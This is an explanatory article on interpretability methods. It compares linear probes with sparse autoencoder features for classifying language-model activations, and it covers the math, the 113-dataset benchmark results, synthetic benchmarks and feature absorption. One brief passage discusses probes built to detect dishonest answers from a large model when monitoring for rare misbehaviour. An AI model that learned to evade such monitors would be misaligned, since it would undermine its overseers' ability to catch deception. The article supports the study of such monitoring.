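# Supervised linear probes and sparse autoencoder features compared on downstream tasks

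## Linear probes, sparse autoencoder latents and how they are compared

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are two methods of reading information from a large language model's internal state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen property of a text, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is trained without labels or a chosen property, breaks the internal state into thousands or millions of candidate features called latents. Someone then has to work out what each latent represents.

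Linear probes came from neuroscience, where researchers fitted linear decoders to recordings of brain activity. Machine-learning researchers adopted the method for artificial networks around 2016, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* SAEs became popular for language models in 2023. Nobody has a list of the features a model really uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. They can instead test whether the SAE helps with a task unrelated to interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs are ever to achieve ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. The linear probe is a natural baseline for such a test because it takes little compute to train and works from the same data.

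### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, called the activation and written $x$ here, with $d$ entries, typically a few thousand. Most of the comparisons use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

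A single entry of $x$ seldom means anything by itself. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) starts from two hypotheses about how models represent concepts. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that a measurement along one concept's direction also picks up a little of every other concept present.

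### Linear probes and difference-in-means

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds the results and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(y=1\mid x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the text has the property and 0 if it does not. Training finds the weights $w$ and intercept $b$ that minimise

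$$-\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)+\alpha R(w)$$

The first term penalises confident mistakes on the labelled examples. The second, the regularisation penalty, discourages large weights to keep the probe from memorising those examples. With an L2 penalty, $R(w)$ is the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all of them somewhat. With an L1 penalty, $R(w)$ is the sum of their absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. Researchers commonly use L2 on raw activations and L1 on SAE latents.

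Difference-in-means is cruder. It takes the average activation of the positive examples and subtracts the average of the negative ones:

$$w_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{x\in H^+}x-\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{x\in H^-}x$$

The score of a new activation is the dot product $w_{\text{DM}}\cdot x$. The method requires no optimisation, so it is fast and hard to get wrong, but it doesn't account for how the dimensions vary together. Logistic regression can give less weight to a direction that separates the averages but is very noisy. Adding a multiple of $w_{\text{DM}}$ to the model's activations during a run can also steer the output towards the concept.

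Terminology differs between papers. For example, Templeton and colleagues use "linear probe" to mean the difference between activations on a few positive and negative examples.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a small network with two layers. In the version of Templeton and colleagues, the encoder computes a value for each latent $i$,

$$f_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i\cdot x+b^{\text{enc}}_i)$$

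where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one for each latent:

$$\hat{x}=b^{\text{dec}}+\sum_i f_i(x)\,W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training minimises the average over many activations of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\|W^{\text{dec}}_i\|$$

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which raises the loss when many latents are active at once. The penalty includes the length of each decoder vector because training could otherwise make every $f_i$ tiny and every decoder vector huge, which would make the penalty very small without changing the reconstruction of $x$.

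Later designs enforce sparsity differently. The SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, use JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. They also penalise the number of active latents (the L0) rather than the sum of their values. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest values. All these designs aim to have only a small number of latents active on any one token, out of a dictionary much wider than $d$. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, fewer than 300 were active per token on average.

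An SAE's encoder computes each latent in the same form as a linear probe, so Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, treat an SAE as a set of linear probes whose labels are unknown. Each latent also has a decoder direction, which writes it back into the activation and is therefore the one used for steering, while the encoder direction is used for detection. The two directions can differ because a good detector must also cancel interference from whatever else is present in the activation.

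### Three ways to make a latent into a classifier

The easiest way to label a latent is to have a language model read texts on which the latent is active and describe what they share. Someone who wants to detect, say, legal language can then search the descriptions, pick the latent that fits best and use its value as the score. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) include a classifier of this kind in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. The classifier's accuracy depends on the description, which may be wrong or may fit only the most striking examples.

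The alternative is to use labelled data to choose among latents that were learned without supervision. Wu and colleagues also do this, by scoring every latent on the labelled training examples and keeping the best. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) fits a separate one-dimensional logistic regression to each latent and records the lowest loss. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trains a linear probe and then finds the latent whose encoder direction is closest to the probe's.

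A k-sparse probe combines several latents. The technique began with individual neurons, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), and carries over directly. Kantamneni and colleagues rank the latents by how much their average value differs between the two classes,

$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1}f_i(x_j)-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0}f_i(x_j)\right|$$

where $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the positive and negative training examples. They keep the top $k$ and train an L1 logistic regression on those. Smith and colleagues also try a second route, in which they raise the L1 penalty until only about $k$ latents keep a non-zero weight and then refit those latents without a penalty.

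| Classifier | What it reads | Do labels choose the latents? | Do labels set the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | All $d$ entries of the activation | No latents involved | Yes: $d$ weights and an intercept |
| Difference-in-means | All $d$ entries of the activation | No latents involved | Yes, through the two averages |
| Latent picked by automatic label | One latent | No | No |
| Latent picked with labelled data | One latent | Yes | At most a slope and an intercept |
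| k-sparse SAE probe | $k$ latents | Yes | Yes: $k$ weights and an intercept |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | All $d$ entries of $\hat{x}$ | No | Yes: $d$ weights and an intercept |

Only one row of the table requires no labels, and even that one needs some to set the score threshold for a yes-or-no answer. The table also omits the labelled validation data that researchers often use to choose the layer, the SAE or the value of $k$. Researchers can also use their knowledge of the task when training the SAE. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic added extra biology text to the training data of SAEs meant for detecting bioweapons prompts. This needs no labels, but the researchers must know in advance what they want to detect.

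### Scores, unfamiliar data and pooling

Most of the comparisons report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or AUC). It equals the probability that the classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, which is convenient for comparing methods but less so for deploying them, because a detector can rank texts very well and still raise too many false alarms at the chosen cut-off.

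Out-of-distribution (OOD) testing scores the classifier on data that differ systematically from its training data, while the label keeps the same meaning. A researcher might train on English prompts and test on French ones, or hold back certain jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safety training) until the test. Monitoring mostly involves OOD data, because the people a monitor has to catch write differently from the examples in the training set.

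Probes and latents both produce a value at every token, and a text needs one verdict. Pooling is the step that gets from many values to one. The simplest choice is to use only the last token, by which point the model has seen the whole text. Others take the mean or the maximum over all tokens, or learn where to look:

$$\text{score}=\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

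In this attention-pooled probe, $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines what information the probe extracts from it. Researchers disagree about which pooling method makes the comparison fair.

None of these scores shows that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers have to intervene, either by steering or by an interchange intervention, which replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses supervision to find which part to replace.

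### Why a probe should win

A probe has the advantage of being trained directly to predict the target. An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations using few active latents, so any latent that matches a target such as "harmful intent" is a by-product.

The SAE also loses information, and a line of algebra shows where. Write $e=x-\hat{x}$ for the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Then any linear probe splits into

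$$w\cdot x+b=(b+w\cdot b^{\text{dec}})+\sum_i f_i(x)\,(w\cdot W^{\text{dec}}_i)+w\cdot e$$

A dense probe is therefore equivalent to a weighted sum over all the latents, plus a term in the reconstruction error $e$. A k-sparse probe drops the error term and all but $k$ of the latents, but it can set its $k$ weights freely. The error term may not be small. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so up to 35% could be in $e$. Explained variance is also the wrong measure for this purpose. If an SAE drops a concept that barely moves the activation, the reconstruction error hardly increases, but a probe could still depend on that concept.

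Even a perfect SAE can lose when the target is spread over several latents. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be independent standard normal values, let the label be the sign of $a+b+c$, and suppose that each of three latents reads one of the values exactly. (Real latents stop at zero; ignore that here.) A classifier that sees some of the values does best to add them up and guess the sign of the total. If that total has correlation $r$ with the full sum, the guess is right with probability

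$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The formula has a geometric derivation. Two normal variables with correlation $r$ behave like the projections of a randomly pointing arrow onto two lines that meet at an angle of $\arccos r$. Their signs disagree only when the arrow points into one of two wedges of that angle, which together make up $\arccos(r)/\pi$ of the circle. With $m$ of the three values, $r=\sqrt{m/3}$. A similar calculation gives the AUROC as $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r/\sqrt{2})$.

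| Classifier | $r$ | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 0.577 | 69.6% | 0.77 |
| Two latents | 0.816 | 80.4% | 0.89 |
| Three latents, or the dense probe | 1 | 100% | 1 |

The dense probe predicts the label well because the sum of three directions is also a direction. Each latent perfectly tracks a real feature, but none of those features is the label. A single latent's accuracy falls as the label has more parts, and for a sum of twenty values, the best single latent is right 57% of the time.

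### Why latents might win anyway

That table assumes the weights are already right, but with few labels they will not be. A flat boundary can perfectly separate 100 examples in 4,096 dimensions under any labelling, even a random one, unless the points happen to line up in some special way. A perfect fit to the training set is therefore no evidence that the weights are right.

The example can be carried further to put a price on this. Suppose the activation has 4,096 independent normal coordinates of equal variance and the label is still the sign of a sum of three of them. Difference-in-means then finds a direction whose correlation with the true sum is about

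$$r\approx\sqrt{\frac{2/\pi}{2/\pi+d/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. At 100 labels that gives an accuracy of about 54%, and at 1,000 about 62%. It takes around 3,200 labels to draw level with one correct latent, which scores 69.6% from the start. The order of the table has reversed.

Ng (2004) proved a general version in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. If a few input features suffice for the task, the number of labels L1 logistic regression needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. For L2 logistic regression, and any other method whose predictions stay the same when the data is rotated, the number grows at least linearly on some tasks. An SAE might supply features of which only a few are needed. Its width would then do little harm to L1 logistic regression, since the natural logarithm of 131,000, a common number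 of latents, is only about 12.

However, Ng's lower bound concerns the worst case, and the equal-variance example is close to it. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, and a dense probe can need far fewer labelled examples where a concept separates the classes by a wide margin. Using latents also requires finding the correct ones. In the example, each correct latent has a correlation of 0.46 with the label. Among 131,000 latents of pure noise, the highest correlation across 100 labelled examples would be about 0.44 by chance, so ranking latents on the labelled data could easily pick a wrong one. With 1,000 examples, the highest chance correlation falls to about 0.14, which removes the problem. Choosing a latent by its automatically generated description also avoids these chance correlations, provided the description is accurate.

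The hope that drew the most interest was that SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues sort what a probe can learn into noise, which fails on any new example; spurious correlations, which hold only in the original kind of data; and true signal, which holds everywhere. More labels remove noise but not spurious correlations, because further examples from the same source contain the same correlations. For example, if the harmful prompts in a collection all end in a full stop and the harmless ones do not, a probe can learn to rely on the full stop whether it is trained on a hundred examples or ten thousand. A dense probe can combine many faint cues of this sort, while a probe on three latents is limited to three features, which should be relevant ones such as danger or violence if the latents are meaningful. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders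 for activation monitoring* (2025) gives a similar reason for trying SAEs, which is that inputs closer to having one meaning each should give an advantage.

The argument depends on three assumptions, and Smith and colleagues came to doubt it. The first is that the concept is a simple function of a few others, but "harmful intent" may instead depend on a complicated mix of judgements by whoever wrote the labels. The second is that the SAE has learned those few concepts cleanly. It may not have; in feature absorption, for instance, a latent for a general concept fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. The third is that the spurious cue has no latent of its own. This assumption seems the weakest to me, because SAEs do learn latents for things like full stops and question marks, and ranking latents by labelled data will readily select one of these. A person reading the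 descriptions of the selected latents could at least notice it and remove it, which is harder with 4,096 unnamed weights.

Another argument for latents doesn't depend on labels. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that a model can encode a concept linearly even when a linear probe can't read it. They estimate that if a model represents a million concepts, with 100 active at a time, a non-linear method could recover them from about 920 dimensions, while a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical model width of 4,096 lies between the two. An SAE's encoder is non-linear because it applies a threshold, which can remove faint interference that a probe would include in its sum. But the encoder is a fixed function fitted to the combinations of concepts in its training text, so it may also fail on new combinations.

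## Classifying text on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test of these arguments. In a February 2025 paper, presented at ICML that July, they trained dense probes and SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. They first tested the probes with plenty of labels, then in the conditions where latents were supposed to help: few labels, imbalanced classes, wrong labels and unfamiliar data. SAE probes brought no consistent benefit in any of these conditions.

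### The tasks and the classifiers

The tasks vary a lot in difficulty. The easiest involve detecting a fixed phrase in a text, such as "living room" or "credit card". Others involve deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a tweet is hateful, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. One involves predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, which is hard for anybody to tell from the headline alone. The texts are between 5 and 1,024 tokens long, and the test sets average 1,945 examples.

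Most of the work uses Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters. For each text the researchers kept a single activation, that of the last token at layer 20. (They also tried pooling over all tokens, which helped the SAE probes until the dense probe got a comparable form of pooling.)

The dense probes were five kinds of classifier trained directly on the model's activations. Two were ordinary logistic regression and PCA regression, which is logistic regression on only the directions along which the activations vary most. The others were nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training examples; XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees; and a small neural network. Each method had ten settings to choose from. Ordinary logistic regression was most often the best.

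Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on latents from a Gemma Scope SAE. The SAEs had widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. The researchers kept the $k$ latents whose average values differed most between the two classes, using $k=16$ for a probe that a person could interpret and $k=128$ for performance.

This way of choosing latents is quick, but it depends on the scale of each latent. Suppose latent A is 20 on 30% of positive texts and 20% of negative ones, and zero otherwise. Latent B is 1 on every positive text and 0 on every negative one. A's averages differ by 2 and B's by 1, so A ranks first, although its AUROC is only 0.55 and B's is 1. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, note the same weakness. They add that rescaling the latents first helped in Kantamneni and colleagues' results when $k$ was below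 32, but was unnecessary for larger $k$. That makes sense, since B would probably be selected anyway when $k$ is 128.

### The quiver of arrows

Choosing the best classifier for each task by its test score would bias the comparison. Three SAEs and two values of $k$ make six SAE probes per task, and one of them will often score highest by luck alone. Suppose that five dense methods and six SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and that each test score has an independent random error of 0.01. The best of the five dense scores will average 0.912, and the best of all eleven will average 0.916, so adding SAE probes would seem to improve performance even though every classifier is equally good.

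To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used a test they call the quiver of arrows. The quiver is the set of methods a practitioner has available. For each task, they train every method in the quiver, pick the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and only then score that one on the test data. They do this once with the dense methods alone and once with the SAE probes added. If $P$ is the dense set and $P'$ the enlarged one, the benefit from SAEs is

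$$\Delta=\text{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{m(P')}-\text{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{m(P)},\qquad m(P)=\arg\max_{p\in P}\text{AUROC}^{\text{val}}_{p}$$

In the example with eleven equal classifiers, $\Delta$ averages zero, as it should. It can also be negative, because an SAE probe may do well on the validation data by luck and be chosen over a better dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding many SAE probes at once makes this more likely. They therefore also compared SAE probes with baselines directly, without the quiver, and the baselines still performed better.

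The researchers used average test scores to choose the SAEs and values of $k$, a small leak of test information that slightly favours SAEs. They chose layer 20 because the dense methods did best there, which slightly favours the dense methods.

### Plenty of labels

With 1,024 training examples, or fewer where the dataset was smaller, an SAE probe achieved the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the set of candidate methods slightly lowered the average test AUROC. The researchers had expected roughly this result, since an SAE has little to add when the training set is large and balanced.

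The table gives the AUROC on seven of the tasks for logistic regression on the raw activation and for SAE probes ($k=128$) from two SAEs with different L0, the average number of active latents per token.

| Task | Dense probe | SAE probe, L0 of 68 | SAE probe, L0 of 408 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Was this historical figure a politician? | 0.750 | 0.738 | 0.746 |
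| Common-sense questions | 0.695 | 0.689 | 0.708 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.836 | 0.854 |
| Multiple-choice arithmetic | 0.979 | 0.880 | 0.938 |
| Is the second sentence neither implied nor contradicted by the first? | 0.856 | 0.788 | 0.807 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 0.891 | 0.785 | 0.823 |

The SAE probes do about as well as the other classifiers when a phrase in the text determines the answer. They fall furthest behind when the model has to relate two pieces of text or infer the answer. One plausible reason is that no single latent represents "these two sentences mean the same". The common-sense questions are an exception, but all three classifiers do poorly on them.

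### Few labels, lopsided classes and wrong labels

To test the effect of scarce data, the researchers used 20 training set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. With very few examples, most methods got a perfect validation score, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of SAE probes, so the quiver usually selected an SAE probe at the smallest sizes. The average test score still did not improve meaningfully at any size.

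In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, one correct latent outperformed a dense probe when labels were scarce, but that latent was known in advance. Here the researchers had to find it with the same few labels.

For class imbalance, they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, using the same share in the test data. Validation selected SAE probes more often at the extremes, but again with no average gain. Across these two conditions and label noise, validation selected SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, so the null result can't be explained by SAE probes never being selected.

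When monitoring for rare misbehaviour, positives may make up less than 5% of examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with between 1 and 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all the available negatives. The full set had 1,750 negatives for detecting spam with Gemma-2-9B, and 340 for detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta. For the five best probes, using all the negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, there was almost no gain.

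They also had a language model write extra spam from the few real examples. SAE probes kept improving with 10 or 20 times the original number of positives, while linear probes levelled off, which is modest evidence in favour of latents. The extra examples were sometimes very similar, so a probe restricted to selected latents may have been less able to learn their shared style.

Label noise needed a different comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues flipped up to half of the training labels at random and tested on clean ones. The validation labels come from the same corrupted pool, so they are a poor guide to which classifier is best. The size of the problem is easy to work out. If a fraction $f$ of the labels in a balanced set is flipped, a classifier whose true AUROC is $A$ will have a measured AUROC of

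$$A_{\text{noisy}}=\frac{1}{2}+(1-2f)\left(A-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With 40% of labels flipped, a classifier with a true AUROC of 0.95 has a measured AUROC of 0.59, and one with a true AUROC of 0.90 has a measured AUROC of 0.58. The validation set for 1,024 examples has about 205 texts, so each measurement has a random error of about 0.04. Choosing between the two classifiers based on these measurements is therefore close to choosing at random.

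The researchers reasoned that a practitioner in this position would use whatever had worked best elsewhere, so they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe, with $k=128$ on the SAE with about 16,000 latents. The SAE probe did better on many individual datasets but worse on average.

### Shifted data and the "living room" latent

Eight of the tasks had a second test set of 300 examples that differed systematically from the training data. Three of these test sets were translations of phrase-detection tasks into another language. For three tasks about people, the researchers altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The test sets for the other two tasks, on grammar and on logical relations between texts, came from an existing collection of harder variants.

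Validation data can't be used to choose between methods here either, because it resembles the training data and so doesn't show which probe will perform better under the shift. The researchers again compared logistic regression with one SAE probe, this time from an SAE with about 131,000 latents and an L0 of 114, which they picked because its latents had published descriptions. Logistic regression generalised better overall, although SAE probes had seemed most promising on unfamiliar data.

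To find out why, they looked at individual latents. Spotting "living room" seems an ideal task for an SAE, because the automatic label for latent 122774 describes mentions of living rooms and parlours. This latent alone has an AUROC of 0.99 on English text, but 0.64 on text translated into French. They then had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and measured the latent's activation on each translation. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one.

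The automatic label was accurate for the English examples used to produce it, but it didn't mention that the latent was restricted to English. A person choosing latents by description would have confidently picked this one. The earlier argument's assumption that the SAE has learned the concept cleanly fails here, because the SAE learned something closer to an English phrase than to the idea of a living room. The dense probe was also trained only on English examples, but it could use everything in the activation, including whatever the model represents in the same way across languages.

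The researchers tested the rival explanation, spurious correlation, by pruning latents. For three of the shifted tasks, they took the eight latents with the largest mean differences and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them. OpenAI's o1 then ranked the descriptions by relevance, with instructions to rank a latent lower if it looked spurious given the coming shift. This setup favors the SAE, since someone running a real monitor would rarely know how the data will change.

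Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task on whether a passage answers a question. It lowered AUROC by 0.077 on the politician task, apparently because no single latent captured the concept. Both gains were small. The living-room latent alone still loses 0.35 AUROC on French text, so removing the other seven latents leaves most of the loss unexplained.

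The latent that o1 ranked last, with a description about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on French text, at 0.648. The living-room latent scored 0.640, and with only 300 examples, that difference could be due to chance. The result is better evidence that all eight latents did poorly than that the laboratory latent is good at detecting French.

### Sparsity, width and newer designs

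Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improved as $k$ increased on almost every dataset, usually gradually. The number of latents in the dictionary hardly mattered. A higher L0 did help, as the table above also shows. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw the same pattern on spam, where an SAE with 262,000 latents and an L0 of 259 did worse than one with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 408.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, offer an explanation for why less sparse SAEs make better sparse probes. If an SAE is limited to fewer latents per token than there are features present, it can reduce its reconstruction error by blending features that often occur together. It also gives latents negative components of features that seldom occur with them. They illustrate this with a latent for French poetry that acquires a negative component of Harry Potter. They also prove that when L0 is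 too low, the correct dictionary does not minimise the reconstruction error, so training moves away from it.

They then trained SAEs at many sparsity levels on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and tested them on Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

This weakens some of the evidence against SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated the main experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, except the one on shifted data, and again found no advantage for SAE probes except on a few datasets. But the SAE in that replication had an L0 of 55. The SAE in the shifted-data test had an L0 of 114, although one with an L0 of 193 existed at the same width. The main Gemma results are less affected because they use the highest L0 available at each width, up to 408.

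To test whether better SAE designs would close the gap, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight published between October 2023 and December 2024: the original ReLU version, an updated ReLU version, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, p-annealing and Matryoshka. All had about 16,000 latents and used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each design, they used the sparsity level with the best average test score at $k=16$. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers reported steady improvements in how well SAEs reconstruct activations over the same period, but these did not bring clearly better classification.

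The tasks have since become a standard test. A Python package, *SAE Probes Benchmark*, runs them on any SAE that the SAELens library can load. It covers the settings with ample data, scarce data and imbalanced classes, but not those with label noise or shifted data.

In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tested a new design, the matched-filter SAE, on the same 113 datasets. It passes the activation through a learned linear map, then uses the same direction both to detect a feature and to reconstruct it. On the 36 tasks of SAEBench, another benchmark, it outperformed the existing SAEs they tried at layers 12 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B. On the 113 datasets it was only marginally better, and an earlier Matryoshka SAE equalled it at layer 12 and outperformed it at layer 20. Of the L0 values they tried, 320 worked best on the 113 datasets, which again suggests that less sparsity than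 usual works better.

The experiments by Noroozi and colleagues don't show that improved SAEs, including their own, have addressed the objections of Kantamneni and colleagues about scarcity, noise, imbalance and shift, as they claim. They ran the 113 datasets only with ample data. Their "dense" comparison also limits the probe to the same number of coordinates as the SAE probe, at most 32 on SAEBench, while an ordinary linear probe uses all 2,304 in the activation. Outperforming this restricted probe shows that latents are better individual units than raw coordinates, but not that they make a better classifier than an ordinary linear probe.

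### An earlier verdict and the fixed layer

Kantamneni and Engels had reached a conclusion more favorable to SAE probes a few months earlier, in a post about a two-week research sprint. They reported that, on about 60 datasets, SAE probes outperformed the dense methods 27% of the time across datasets and training sizes, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, SAE probes did better on up to 40% of datasets. They called SAE probes a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit, but withdrew that judgement when the full paper appeared.

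The two sets of results for scarce data conflict less than they seem to. A method that wins a third of the time is useful only if someone can predict when it will win, and 20 labels leave too little validation data for that. The post had found that SAE probes also suffered their worst losses at small training sizes, and the quiver test counts those losses.

The cause of the reversal on label noise is harder to identify. The number of datasets nearly doubled, and the SAE probe changed from one built on a million latents to one built on 16,000, with a different penalty. Any of these changes could have removed the advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues write that several of their early findings in favour of SAEs disappeared once they built a proper dense baseline.

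A reader of the study also objected that using one layer for every task handicaps sparse probes. A model might represent a concept with one or two clean features at layer 12 but only as a diffuse pattern by layer 20. A dense probe can still add up many weak signals at layer 20, while a probe limited to 16 latents cannot. Selecting the layer for each method on the validation data, as part of the quiver, would remedy this.

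This is a fair criticism, and the choice of layer 20 for its dense results makes it stronger. How much it matters is less clear, since a probe at $k=128$ can already combine quite a few weak signals. The later runs on Gemma-2-2B found only marginal gains from a new design at both layers 12 and 20, but each also used a single layer for all 113 tasks, so they do not show how much the criticism matters.

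The same reader doubted that even a perfect SAE would outperform probes in such a comparison, since the labels people care about need not match the features a model uses. Kantamneni and colleagues also write that a dictionary of the model's true features might give only a mild advantage over ordinary probes, and they propose experiments on toy models whose features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses synthetic activations with known features, and dense probes outperform SAEs there too.

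## Synthetic activations whose features are known

A probe can beat a latent on a real model for two reasons. The model may represent the concept as a single unit that the SAE failed to learn, or it may have no such unit, in which case no dictionary could contain one. "Politician" might correspond to one direction in Gemma's activations or to a loose mixture of twenty, and nobody can check which.

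Synthetic activations rule out the second reason. A researcher chooses a set of feature directions, randomly selects which features are active in each example, and adds their directions together to get the activation. The label is whether a chosen feature was active. Each label therefore corresponds to exactly one direction, so a latent that still does worse than a probe must have failed to fully capture that feature.

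### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, does this with 16,384 features in activations of 768 entries. They estimate that the features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Each activation is

$$x=b+\sum_i c_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero for most features) and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time.

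The generator chooses which features are active by drawing a random number for each, with slight correlations between features, and switching on those whose number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds make the most common feature active in about 40% of examples and the rarest in 0.05%. The generator then enforces a hierarchy on 10,880 of the features. In this hierarchy, a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and only one child of a parent can be active at once, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

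Accuracy and AUROC say little about features this rare. Suppose a feature is active in 1 example out of 1,000, and a detector catches every case but also raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the other examples. Its accuracy is 99.9% and its AUROC is at least 0.999, yet half its alarms are false. The benchmark therefore uses F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall $R$ (the share of real cases caught):

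$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The detector in the example has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents. They matched each latent to the true feature closest to its decoder direction and scored it as a detector of that feature. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, peaked at a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regressions trained to detect the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974.

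The two averages are not quite comparable, because a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero, while each probe had a threshold tuned on labelled data to maximise F1. Two latents can also match the same feature, so the averages may cover different features. The probes had over a million labelled examples, so the result doesn't show whether latents help when labels are scarce.

SAEs can score above 0.88 on this benchmark. In *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes*, Chanin (2026) describes leaving Anthropic's Claude to improve the SAE. F1 reached 0.95 overnight and 0.97 within another day, matching the probes. A commenter reported 0.989 from a similar attempt. These SAEs were still trained without labels, but Claude chose between designs by scoring them against the true features, which nobody can do for a real model. Chanin suspects that some of the gains are specific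 to this synthetic dataset, and early trials on language models gave mixed results.

The original result shows that standard SAEs can miss features even when every feature is a single direction, which is the case SAEs are designed for. Nonlinear concepts therefore can't explain all SAE failures. But the result doesn't show how many of the losses on real models come from missing such features. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, and some real concepts may not be single directions. Real labels, unlike the benchmark's, also may not match any feature.

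### Ways to miss a feature

**Absorption**, in which a specific latent takes over cases that a more general one should cover, results from the sparsity penalty. Suppose an SAE has to represent the word "short", which has two features, "starts with S" and "is the word *short*", whose directions are perpendicular and of length 1. Using a latent for each adds $1+1=2$ to the sparsity penalty. A single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well and adds only $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the S direction and a "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short".

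*A is for Absorption* reproduces feature absorption with four artificial features. One was active in 25% of examples, and another in 5%, always together with the first. The SAE's latent for the first feature missed exactly the examples where both were active, a fifth of those it should have detected. With perfect precision, that gives an F1 of 0.89.

The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81 but is inactive on "short", which activates a latent for that particular word instead. Deleting the "short" latent's contribution sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent. A linear probe could still read the first letter from the activation, but the information was in a latent that someone looking for S-words would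 not think to check. *SAEBench* (2025) warns that such gaps can look arbitrary, with a latent active on 95% of S-words and inactive on the rest.

**Splitting** is milder. In another Gemma SAE, one latent covers words that start with a lowercase "l" and another covers words that start with a capital "L". Either latent alone detects the letter poorly, but a k-sparse probe with $k=2$ can use both. Splitting therefore hurts a classifier that uses one latent much more than one that uses sixteen.
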